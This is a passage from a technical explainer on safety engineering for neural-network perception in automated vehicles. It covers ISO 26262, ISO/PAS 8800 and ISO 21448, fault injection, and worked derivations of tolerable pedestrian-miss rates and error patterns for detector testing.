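| Trained model | It has learned to recognise pavements instead of people | Partly: testing works, but reading the weights does not |

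Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 contains a gap analysis that compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. The annex is informative, so developers don't have to follow it. ISO's free preview of the August 2024 draft shows only the annex's headings, with a short part on system development and a much longer one on software. The introduction says that the document adapts ISO 26262's rules on systems, software and supporting processes. The introduction does not mention the hardware rules, which suggests that they apply to an AI chip unchanged.

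### Which software methods still work

The first systematic comparison available to the public is *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which assessed whether developers could use each of the 75 software techniques in the standard's first edition on a trained model. It found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply at all.

Some techniques, such as testing at boundary values, carry over unchanged because they treat the component as a closed box. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the implementation step by step. The techniques that do not apply concern program text. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes helps people spot bugs in code, but a network has no such variable names. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the purpose of each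 technique, which for the naming rule is clarity, and let developers achieve it by other means.

A longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), traced the problem to two obstacles, and a pedestrian detector faces both. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can understand a neural network by reading its weights. The paper calculated what share of the methods remains usable with each obstacle alone, giving more weight to methods that the standard recommends more strongly. With a full specification but an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspection and code analysis. With a readable model but no specification, about half of each remain usable.

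Structural coverage can be measured for a neural network, but it is of little value there. Testers of ordinary software measure which statements and branches their tests have run, because a line that no test has reached may hide a bug. A typical image network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, so a few photographs may run every line of its code. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network can recognise, for example, pedestrians at dusk. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's units the tests have activated. Salay and Czarnecki accept that such measures can serve the original purpose of structural coverage, but they require any test images added to increase coverage to meet the dataset requirements as well.

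ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled part of the gap these analyses described. The older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, still do not explicitly mention deep networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026).

### Data, training and tools

When a team trains a network, much of the work that would go into reviewing ordinary code goes into the dataset instead. ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets their own life cycle, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For the pedestrian detector, a team might require a label on every person above a certain size in the image, and forbid the same street from appearing in both the training and the test images. A second person can check the first rule by relabelling a sample, and a program that searches for near-identical images can help check the second.

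Dataset requirements also settle whether a gap in the training data counts as a fault or as a cause of functional insufficiency. Salay and colleagues count a flawed training set among the faults peculiar to machine learning, while Burton treats gaps in the data as a cause of functional insufficiencies. Both can be right about the same dataset. If the team required 2,000 images of backlit pedestrians and collected 200, it made a development mistake that a check should have caught. If nobody thought of backlit pedestrians, the team met its requirements, but the specification was insufficient. Writing down more dataset requirements therefore turns some insufficiencies into mistakes that ordinary quality control can find.

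The training process needs similar control. Salay and Czarnecki ask for an analysis of four things:

- differences between training and operation, such as a camera mounted at another angle
- gradual changes in the world, such as new buildings and street furniture
- whether the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, reflects safety
- protection against overfitting, in which the network learns accidental details of its training images

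The loss function needs particular care because a common choice would penalise missing a pedestrian just in front of the car no more than missing one on a distant pavement. Salay and Czarnecki also want evidence that the features a model uses are causally related to its answer. If most of a dataset's photographs of people were taken on sunny days, average brightness might predict pedestrians well in that dataset, but it would be an unacceptable basis for braking.

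Even a well-controlled training process may not produce the same network twice. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on unchanged data can produce different weights, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A team should therefore record the data and code versions, the settings and the random starting values, and repeat its tests after each retraining.

Developers also need confidence in their tools. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists confidence in software tools and in pre-existing software among the processes that ISO 26262 demands. Engineers ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or fail to reveal one, and how likely they are to notice. A malfunctioning compiler will often produce a program that crashes, but a training framework that mirrors images without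 mirroring their bounding boxes produces a network that runs normally and detects people slightly less well, so its users are less likely to notice. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in tools and treats AI frameworks separately from other tools. Developers can check a framework by training on a tiny dataset with a known correct result before using it on the real dataset.

### From the workstation to the car

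The network that runs in the vehicle often differs slightly from the one developers test on a workstation. To fit the network on a small chip, developers may store each weight in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in training, remove connections that contribute little, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one. A compiler then rearranges the calculations for the chip. Each of these steps can change the network's output even if no one makes a mistake.

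ISO 26262 already requires developers to match test conditions to those in the vehicle as closely as possible and to analyse the remaining differences. Salay and Czarnecki consider this rule even more important for machine learning, because a model can adapt to details of the training environment that are missing on the road. The ISO/PAS 8800 annex on architectural and development measures has a section on the target hardware, with headings for optimising the model, training a smaller model from a larger one, and analysing the differences.

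The natural check is to run the same images through both versions and compare their boxes. An average score is not enough, because the compressed version might score almost the same while missing many of the smallest figures, and a small figure may be a child or an adult whom the car has to detect from far away.

### Breaking the network on purpose

Engineers test protection against hardware faults by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. A bit flip in a weight can have a very small or very large effect, depending on which bit flips. A 32-bit number in the usual format has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its scale, and 23 for its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the value 0.5 from 0 to 1 changes the value to about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than one part in a million.

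The most worrying recent results come from *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the network in OpenPilot by connecting it to a driving simulator. OpenPilot is an open-source driver assistance system that steers and controls speed under supervision. Each fault flipped two bits in the stored weights and persisted from image to image, because the network kept using the damaged weights.

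Zhao and colleagues first flipped bits at random. The car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs and left its lane in 1%, the same lane-departure rate as without any fault. It never crashed. They then used a program to find the flips that moved the predicted path furthest, searching the 100 weights with the most influence on that path. The program triggered these flips at dangerous moments, such as when the car was already close to the one ahead. In 400 simulated drives with these faults, the car followed too closely in 42% and left its lane in 76%. It hit the vehicle ahead in 24.5% and had a side collision in 61%. Triggering the flips at random times instead lowered these rates only moderately, so the choice of bits mattered most.

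These percentages show that a small random sample is poor evidence of safety. An OpenPilot-sized network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, and a few hundred random trials cannot establish how many are dangerous. The percentages do not predict how often radiation will cause a crash, because they come from a search for the worst bits. An attacker who can alter memory could carry out the same search.

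Common error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but can only detect two. If two bits flipped, the car would have to respond to the detected error, perhaps by reloading the weights or handing control to the driver. Zhao and colleagues did not test any such protection.

*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) tested whether the choice of activation function can protect a network against flipped bits in its weights. Each unit of a network applies this function to its result before passing it on. The networks tested assign a class to every pixel of an image, and a fault counted as harmful if even one pixel changed class. Flips in the highest exponent bit did the most damage, while flips in the 23 lowest bits caused hardly any errors. One common activation function lets any positive number through, however large. Functions that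 squeeze every result into a fixed range contained the huge values that flips can produce, and networks that used them had fewer weights in which a flip was critical.

*Safe-NEureka* (2026) injected 100,000 faults per scenario into the circuits of a simulated AI accelerator for satellites. Without protection, between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults produced a wrong result. The paper compared the unprotected design with one that has a redundant mode. Redundancy can help against random faults, although it would repeat a systematic one.

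The studies use different networks and different definitions of harm, so combining their figures would not give a general failure rate for neural networks. A car maker needs to inject faults into its own network on its own chip and record both whether the output changed and whether the car still brakes.

### Can a trained network have an ASIL?

People in the field disagree about whether a developer can claim, say, ASIL B for the trained network itself, as opposed to the code and chip around it.

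Those in favour of applying an ASIL to a neural network can appeal to the principle behind ISO 26262. As Salay and Czarnecki describe it, if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level. The standard does not require developers to measure the error rate of handwritten code, which also contains undiscovered bugs. Salay and Czarnecki propose keeping this principle and changing the activities, so that the rigour applied to datasets, training and tests matches the ASIL. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adopts the same approach and observes that ISO/PAS 8800 already moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to data and tools. There is also a practical argument that without an ASIL for the network, a project would have no agreed way to demand more care for a driverless taxi than for a parking aid.

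The opponents answer that rigour does not have the same effect on a network. When a test reveals a bug in ordinary code, a programmer can correct it so that the code handles every known case, but a carefully trained detector will usually still fail on some of its test images. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) says that the output can be wrong even if the developers followed a reliable process completely. Salay and colleagues add that at high ASILs, more or better training data is unlikely to reduce the error rate enough, because the possible inputs vary too much. In their count, most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied to machine learning belonged to the lower ASILs.

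A common way to avoid the dispute is to assign the ASIL to a separate monitor. Skoglund and colleagues add a simple non-AI monitor to their battery model. It uses voltage and temperature to block charge estimates that could lead to overheating, and developers can build it to a high integrity level. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) also argues for a monitor whose correctness engineers can verify, so that the safety argument no longer depends on the network. But Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor must be able to intervene in every type of AI failure. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the AI.

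That condition is much harder to meet for pedestrians than for batteries. A monitor could block emergency braking when the radar shows an empty road. But to detect that the network has missed a pedestrian, the monitor would have to find that person itself, so it would be a second pedestrian detector with the same difficulties as the first.

The opponents have the better argument about what an ASIL proves. A team can reasonably say that it developed its network with the care that ASIL B demands, which is useful to know because careless labelling and faulty tools do cause accidents. But to conclude that the network detects enough pedestrians, someone would have to show how much each additional level of rigour reduces dangerous misses. As a compromise, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) suggests that developers continue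 to avoid and remove systematic faults, but also estimate how often the remaining ones will take effect and compare the estimate with a target. According to the paper, this is reasonable for learned components in particular because some faults are likely to remain and methods exist for estimating their effects.

### Unsafe without a fault

Even if the labels are correct, the tools work, the chip is sound and compression has changed nothing, the network can still miss the woman with the low sun behind her.

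Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of inaccuracy inherent in learning. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent a perfect detector. The training images are only a sample of the world, so the best network for those images may not be the best for the road. And training usually stops at a good set of weights, though a better one may exist. These inaccuracies add to ordinary problems such as rounding. No debugging tool will find them, because every part works as designed.

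The developers also cannot compare the network with a complete description of correct behaviour. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The team can answer these questions with written limits, but it cannot list the correct output for every possible image. An engineer who investigates the low-sun accident may therefore find nothing to repair, but she can collect more backlit images, add a sensor that does not depend on sunlight, or keep the car from driving in such conditions.

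## How is the permitted rate of AI errors calculated?

Even a pedestrian detector with no faults will miss some people, so the vehicle's engineers must decide how many misses to tolerate. They start from an acceptance criterion for the whole function, such as a rate of serious collisions per hour, and work backwards to a tolerable miss rate for the detector. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs, because several are estimates or judgements that can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

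### Choosing an acceptance criterion

ISO 21448 does not set a tolerable accident rate. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four principles that the standard offers car makers for choosing one:

- "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) means that the maker keeps reducing the risk until further measures would no longer be reasonable.
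- Minimal endogenous mortality limits the risk of death that a new system may add to the lowest rate any age group already faces.
- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires the new system to be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use.
- A positive risk balance requires the system to reduce risk overall compared with human driving.

A car maker needs a numerical criterion to derive an error rate for a detector. However, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the binding clauses of ISO 21448 would let the car maker evaluate every risk without numbers.

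ALARP gives no figure in advance either, because the acceptable level depends on what further measures could achieve. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) adds that engineers still lack a good way to estimate the risk from functional insufficiencies, since automated vehicles may drive differently from the human drivers in existing accident statistics. A maker can still apply ALARP on top of a numerical limit by reducing the risk further wherever practicable.

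According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the positive risk balance had attracted the most attention for automated driving. A German government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if it promised at least to reduce harm compared with human driving.

To apply this principle, engineers need to know how often human drivers cause harm. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculate a baseline for German motorways, which had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019 over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an assumed average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident in about 130,000 hours. They consider a good target to be 10 to 100 times better than a human, or about one severe accident in 1 million to 10 million hours (10^-6 to 10^-7 an hour).

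*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the development of BMW's first Level 3 system, expresses the required improvement over human drivers as a formula. For each level of injury, the system's rate multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1 must stay below the human rate. Its example assumes 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving in motorway traffic jams, or 1.5 × 10^-7 an hour. BMW's engineers and their co-authors chose such figures to explain the method and warn that the figures are not realistic. They count only crashes that the system causes and exclude those that another road user's misconduct makes unavoidable.

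Aviation is stricter. Putze and colleagues report a limit of 10^-9 per hour for catastrophic failures, although one such failure can kill everyone on an aircraft.

The choice of human baseline matters as much as the safety factor. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends using figures from a comparable ODD rather than simply a national fatality rate. It also mentions a comparison with unimpaired drivers only, which would be harder to pass, and considers whether the system puts vulnerable road users at greater risk. Few cities would want a taxi that hit more pedestrians than human drivers do, even if it protected its passengers well enough to have a positive balance overall.

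Restricting the ODD can also make the criterion stricter. If a maker excludes the roads where people crash most, the human crash rate on the remaining roads is lower, so the system must crash less often to beat it.

A criterion for false braking needs a different baseline. In an example in ISO 21448, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the total distance vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. To be cautious, they use the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, and may add a safety factor. The comparison is strict in that most needless braking ends without a collision, but lenient in that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause.

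### Working backwards to the detector

The driverless taxi can serve as an example. These numbers are invented:

- The maker tolerates 10^-7 serious collisions an hour, or one in ten million hours.
- It grants half of this to missed pedestrians. The other half has to cover everything else, including false braking and brake failures.
- The taxi has 0.01 critical encounters an hour. In other words, once in 100 hours it must brake to avoid hitting a pedestrian.
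- If the detector misses her, the chance of a serious collision is 0.1. She may step back in time, or the car may be moving too slowly to injure her seriously.

The permitted probability of a miss is the tolerable accident rate, times the share granted to this cause, divided by the encounter rate and by the chance that a miss ends in harm:

(10^-7 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.1) = 5 × 10^-5 misses per encounter

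The denominator, 0.001, is the number of serious collisions per hour that the taxi would have if the detector missed every pedestrian. The numerator is the number per hour that the maker will accept from missed pedestrians. The detector may therefore miss at most one pedestrian in 20,000 critical encounters.

At these rates, a fleet of 10,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day would have about 1,000 critical encounters a day. It would miss a pedestrian every 20 days and have a serious collision from a miss every 200 days, so even a very low acceptance criterion allows some people to be injured.

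The limit applies to encounters rather than single images, because missing an object in one image rarely does harm. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) therefore sets the limit on hazardous error patterns, such as failing to detect a pedestrian for too long.

Some errors need a limit per hour instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* distinguishes short events that require a reaction, such as a pedestrian stepping out, from lasting situations, in which an error at any moment can be dangerous. For lasting situations, engineers replace the encounter rate with the share of driving time spent in them.

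False braking with another car close behind can be treated in this way. Suppose the maker grants it a tenth of the total, or 10^-8 serious collisions an hour. Another car follows closely 10% of the time, its driver fails to react in one case out of ten, and 5% of the resulting collisions are serious. The limit is then:

10^-8 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 2 × 10^-5 false stops an hour

That is one in 50,000 hours. ISO 21448 uses the same division in an annex, with one probability each for exposure, controllability and severity.

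This limit still applies to the car's behaviour, but engineers can use it to derive a limit for the software. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that counts the software's false predictions of a collision, only some of which make the car brake. If one false prediction in 100 led to braking, the perception and prediction software could make up to 2 × 10^-3 false predictions an hour. That fraction is difficult to establish. Engineers would like to estimate it from recordings made with earlier systems, but they would have to show that the new system produces the same kind of false predictions.

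### Adding a second sensor

One miss in 20,000 is a demanding limit for a single network, so engineers look for help from the rest of the car. Suppose the taxi also has a radar that misses 1% of pedestrians in critical encounters, and it brakes if either sensor detects someone. The car now fails only when both miss. If their misses are independent, the two probabilities multiply, and the network's limit becomes:

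5 × 10^-5 / 0.01 = 5 × 10^-3

The network may now miss one pedestrian in 200.

But the misses may not be independent. A person who steps out from behind a parked van, for example, may be hidden from both sensors until it is too late. Suppose that 5% of the network's misses have a cause that makes the radar miss as well, and that in the other 95% the radar misses at its usual rate of 1%. The probability that the radar misses a pedestrian whom the network has already missed is then:

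0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The network's limit is 5 × 10^-5 / 0.0595, or about 8.4 × 10^-4, which is roughly one miss in 1,200. This is about six times stricter than the limit under independence. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Network misses that share a cause with the radar's | Limit for the network, per encounter |
|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 5 × 10^-3 |
| 1% | 2.5 × 10^-3 |
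| 5% | 8.4 × 10^-4 |
| 20% | 2.4 × 10^-4 |
| 100% (the radar never helps) | 5 × 10^-5 |

At a share of 5%, a better radar would hardly help. Even if it missed people only in the shared cases, the network's limit would rise only to 5 × 10^-5 / 0.05, or 10^-3. The engineers would gain more by finding out what the shared cases have in common and choosing a sensor that is not affected by it.

A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian also brakes for the false alarms of both. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* avoids this by using three sensors and braking when at least two agree. In its example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. A sensor that missed no pedestrians in 1,000 encounters can still miss one, so the example adds a small allowance and estimates the miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors are independent,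 the probability that at least two miss the same person is about 1.1 × 10^-5, roughly 100 times lower than for the best sensor alone.

This result depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If some shared cause made two sensors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, that alone would make the failure probability about nine times higher than the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would probably contain no such case. The framework gives a plausible shared cause, which is that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background. It recommends training the channels on independent datasets and modelling whatever dependence remains. For the modelling, Betschinske and colleagues mention the beta-binomial model, which allows for sensors that tend to fail together.

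Redundancy relaxes the error limit but not necessarily the ASIL. In the framework, the three sensor channels keep the ASIL of the safety goal because ASIL decomposition requires each channel to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and a channel with a noticeable miss rate cannot do so.

### Published derivations

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* works through the calculation for several traffic situations. In one, a car has stopped between two lanes of a traffic jam. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car behind has to avoid driving into it. The example assumes that this happens once in 50 operating hours, that a car that does not react always collides, and that one such collision in ten is fatal. With a budget of 10^-9 fatal accidents an hour, the limit is:

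10^-9 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10^-7 failures per encounter

The limit of one failure in two million encounters applies to the whole chain from sensors to brakes, so the perception system must do at least as well. According to the framework, the design has to rely on redundancy. Under ISO 26262, the same hazard gets only ASIL B because the situation is fairly rare. An AI team that saw only the ASIL would have little idea how strict the error limit was.

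The calculation can also show that no requirement is needed. One example in the framework is a tree falling between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. The estimated rate is 6 × 10^-9 such events an hour, with a severe injury in one out of ten if the car never reacts. The resulting risk of severe injury, 6 × 10^-10 an hour, is small enough to accept, so the detector does not need to recognise falling trees.

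Oboril and colleagues derive a limit for the perception system itself in a car that follows others on a motorway. They used drone recordings of German motorway traffic to estimate how much of the time an undetected vehicle ahead would lead to a collision. The estimates were 31% at 80 to 100 km/h, 18% at 100 to 130 km/h and 12% above that. Weighted by how much time cars spend at each speed, the average is about 20%. Dividing a target of one severe accident in a million hours by 20% gives a limit of 5 × 10^-6 severe misses an hour, or one in 200,000 hours.

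The calculation assumes that misses are independent of the traffic situation and speed, and that the planning software makes no dangerous mistakes. It also treats every image as a new situation, so a miss that lasts for 17 images counts as 17 misses. The traffic data come from human drivers, who may get into dangerous situations more or less often than an automated car would.

Oboril and colleagues also applied the method in reverse, testing a lidar detector from academic research on 1.4 hours of recordings. It had three severe misses, which lasted 17 images in total. Counting each image as an error gives about 12 an hour, more than two million times the limit. Because the test used a single sensor and so little data, it doesn't show how well detectors in cars on the road perform, and Oboril and colleagues expect those to be far better. But it does illustrate that a detector can find around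 90% of objects, a respectable score, and still be far from meeting a safety limit.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also works upwards from measured errors. It multiplies a misperception rate of 0.23 by the rate of critical situations, assumed to be one every 500 metres, and assumes that every hazardous misperception causes a crash. The result is 5.1 × 10^-4. At the assumed 40 km/h, the car would meet 80 critical situations an hour and crash in about 18 of them. A car that crashed this often would not be on the road, so the cautious assumption about crashes makes the figure useless as a forecast, but it can still be used to compare two versions of a detector. The paper leaves the user to define the permitted value, which a safety expert would have to compare with the result.

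These derivations use the same method but count different things. BMW's limit is per encounter and covers the whole car, Oboril and colleagues' is per hour and covers perception, and the 2025 calculation gives a rate per image. Anyone who uses a figure from one of them also has to use its definition of an error.

### How far to trust the inputs

An error in the encounter rate or the chance of harm changes the limit by the same factor. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the taxi's limit could be anywhere between about 5.6 × 10^-6 and 4.5 × 10^-4.

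Engineers can improve the estimate of the encounter rate with data from cars already on the road, but the new car may not meet pedestrians as often. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, argues that changing the detector should normally leave exposure unchanged, unless the car takes the detector's weaknesses into account, for example by avoiding busy roads where it performs badly. Putze and colleagues are more sceptical, because route planning alone can change how often a car meets a given danger. They criticise the ISO 21448 example for treating such quantities as known from field data, and hold that the maker must validate each probability for its own system or justify not doing so. This seems right for a driverless taxi, which chooses its own routes, but less pressing for emergency braking in a car that a person drives.

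The mix of conditions matters as well as the number of encounters. Burton defines the acceptance criterion for a learned component as a minimum probability that it keeps its guarantees, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the ODD. He says nobody can fully know these weights for a system as complex as automated driving. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in low sun and one in 100,000 otherwise. If 1% of critical encounters happen in low sun, its overall miss rate is 2 × 10^-5, which meets the taxi's limit of 5 × 10^-5. In a city where the share is 5%, the same detector has a miss rate of 6 × 10^-5, which exceeds the limit.

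The share granted to each cause is a choice, because no measurement could show that half is the right share for missed pedestrians. A tenth would have been just as defensible, and would have lowered the limit to 10^-5. BMW's framework treats these shares as provisional and lets engineers move them between hazards as they learn how well the system performs. This is reasonable as long as the total stays within the acceptance criterion, but the AI team's limit is likely to change during the project and may become stricter.

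Engineers can keep to the total only if they have a complete list of hazards. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the sum they need, which multiplies crash probability, consequences and exposure for each scenario and adds the results over all scenarios in the ODD. Putze and colleagues found that the ISO 21448 example leaves out this addition and derives a limit as if only one hazardous behaviour could cause the harm. They describe an automated car driving behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may follow too closely, or may swerve badly when the ice falls. Either mistake can end with the ice hitting the car, so both have to share one allowance.

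In its illustrative figures, BMW assumed that human driving causes 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 10^-8 an hour. It allowed 10^-9 an hour for the car stopped between two lanes, so ten hazards of that size would use up the entire human rate before any safety factor is applied.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) instead sets a tolerable rate for each severity of harm, which no single type of scenario may exceed. This avoids arguments about shares, but the total permitted risk then depends on how many types of scenario the assessors distinguish. Splitting "pedestrian crossing" into "adult crossing" and "child crossing" would double the allowance for pedestrian crossings unless there were also a limit on the sum.

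The last weakness is that the formula multiplies an average probability of a miss by an average chance of harm, which gives the right answer only if misses are no more common where they are more dangerous. That is probably untrue for pedestrians. In the following invented example, the detector performs worse in the dark, when the taxi also drives faster because the streets are emptier.

| | Daylight | Darkness |
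|---|---|---|
| Share of critical encounters | 80% | 20% |
| Misses per encounter | 1 × 10^-5 | 2.1 × 10^-4 |
| Chance that a miss causes a serious collision | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The average miss probability is exactly 5 × 10^-5 and the average chance of harm exactly 0.1, so the detector meets its limit. But the taxi has 1.3 × 10^-5 serious collisions per encounter, 2.6 times the 5 × 10^-6 the maker meant to allow.

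Putze and colleagues identify the same problem in the ISO 21448 formula, which treats the probability of severe harm as independent of what the car did before the collision. A car that brakes late hits a pedestrian more slowly than one that does not brake at all. BMW's framework gives the example of trucks, which are harder to track because of their length and may cause different injuries in a collision. It advises engineers either to use cautious estimates for such scenarios or to divide them into narrower ones.

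For the taxi, dividing the scenario means setting separate limits for daylight and darkness. If the maker splits the allowance for missed pedestrians equally between the two, the limits are about 6.3 × 10^-5 misses per encounter in daylight and 4.2 × 10^-5 in darkness. The detector in the table easily meets the daylight limit, but in darkness it misses five times as many pedestrians as the limit allows.

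## Which errors count, and how is the limit turned into a test of the model?

The limits calculated for the taxi's detector apply to encounters with pedestrians. A test of the detector gives a result for each image, and one encounter can contain dozens of images. To compare the test results with the limits, engineers have to decide how many misses in individual images, and in what order, count as one missed pedestrian.

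### Why a single missed image rarely matters

The tracking software can bridge a short gap in detection. If a longer gap interrupts the braking, the car can often compensate by braking harder afterwards. At 54 km/h a car travels 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when the obstacle is 100 metres away. A gap of two seconds brings the car 30 metres closer, and by then the brakes may be too weak to stop it in time.

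Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that ISO 21448 has no concept for the difference between a momentary error and a lasting one. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds this distinction. An error sequence records when errors occur, and it is hazardous if it makes the vehicle behave dangerously. A hazardous error pattern describes many such sequences with a single rule, such as "the detector misses the obstacle in at least 19 of 150 images". STEAM describes the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, for example as a failure to brake for at least two seconds in total during one approach.

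A pattern can also specify how large an error is. In one of their calculations, a car approaching a stopped vehicle always brakes half as hard as necessary, as it would if it took the remaining distance to be twice its true length. The car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2 metres, because it keeps recalculating and brakes harder as it gets closer. That point is 5 metres short of the stopped vehicle, so there is no collision.

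### Working backwards from the collision

The method that goes with STEAM is MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors). Engineers start with dangerous behaviour of the vehicle and work back through its software to the AI component. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate the method on an automated speed control.

In their example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short after 15 seconds. In their model, if something interrupts the braking, the car speeds up again towards 54 km/h, then brakes harder once the interruption ends. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s², so a collision follows only if it then needs to brake harder than that.

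The timing of an interruption matters as well as its length. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to a collision at 6 metres a second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment had the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore assume the worst timing for every total duration, which gives the following limits. The severity classes are those of ISO 26262, applied here to belted front-seat occupants of the approaching car.

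| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | S3 |

The model divides the 15-second approach into 150 steps of a tenth of a second. No collision is possible if the interruptions take up fewer than 19 steps. The difference between a harmless interruption and one that could cause injuries of class S3, which includes fatal injuries, is only 1.6 seconds.

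Engineers next work out which errors inside the car could cause 19 such steps. For each component, they look for the weakest precondition, the broadest set of input errors that would produce the dangerous output. The speed controller fails to brake whenever the tracker reports no vehicle ahead, so 19 steps without braking require 19 steps without a tracked vehicle. The tracker drops a vehicle only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive images. It can therefore make up for some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so the detector must have missed the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 images. Many sequences with 19 misses are harmless, because the misses are scattered or come at a safe moment. The rule still counts them all, which makes it stricter than necessary but simple to test.

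The backward reasoning stops at the neural network because nobody can work out from its weights which images would make it miss the vehicle. Testers run the network on recordings and estimate how often the pattern occurs, separately for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather. The acceptance criterion sets an upper bound on that rate. Engineers calculate this bound in the same way as the taxi's limit per encounter.

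Suppose the car comes up behind a stationary vehicle twice an hour, the maker accepts 10^-7 collisions an hour from this cause, and engineers cautiously assume that the pattern always ends in a collision. The detector may then produce the pattern in at most one in 20 million approaches (5 × 10^-8).

### Checking the pattern against real driving software

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared the method's prediction with a complete automated driving system running in a detailed simulator. This system used a lidar detector and normally came to a stop within 56 images. After they adjusted the model to the system's speeds and reaction times, it predicted that 16 missed images would be safe, of which braking could make up for 7 and the tracker would bridge 9.

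They then removed the stationary vehicle from the detector's output for a varying number of consecutive images at the worst moment, and repeated each test 100 times. When the vehicle was missing for 23 images, the car never collided. With 24 it collided in 17% of runs, and with 27 in all of them. The prediction of 16 was too cautious mainly because the real software accelerated the car less during the gap than was assumed in the model.

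Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that the maker should limit how often the detector misses 24 or more of 56 images. The threshold of 24 relies on the simulations, while safety can be shown from the model only for runs of up to 16 misses. A hundred simulations without a collision are consistent with a collision probability of up to about 3%, so a cautious maker might prefer to count 17 or more misses as an error.

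The pattern also shows that an average miss rate is a poor measure of danger. If a detector missed 5% of images at random and independently, the chance of 24 or more misses in 56 images would be negligible, about 5 × 10^-17. In practice, whatever hides an object in one image, such as glare or an unusual shape, is usually still there in the next. Nearly all the danger therefore comes from misses that persist from image to image, and a 5% average doesn't show how many of those there are.

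MoSAFE has so far covered a small part of driving. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios, which involve braking, accelerating or giving way but not steering. The method also needs conventional software between the AI component and the brakes. If the driving software consists mainly of connected neural networks, people cannot interpret the signals passing between them, so an engineer cannot write a limit for those signals.

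### The stop-sign requirements

The stop-sign detector that Hawkins describes for BSI has requirements for single images. He starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which he does not specify. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. They then convert this probability into a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

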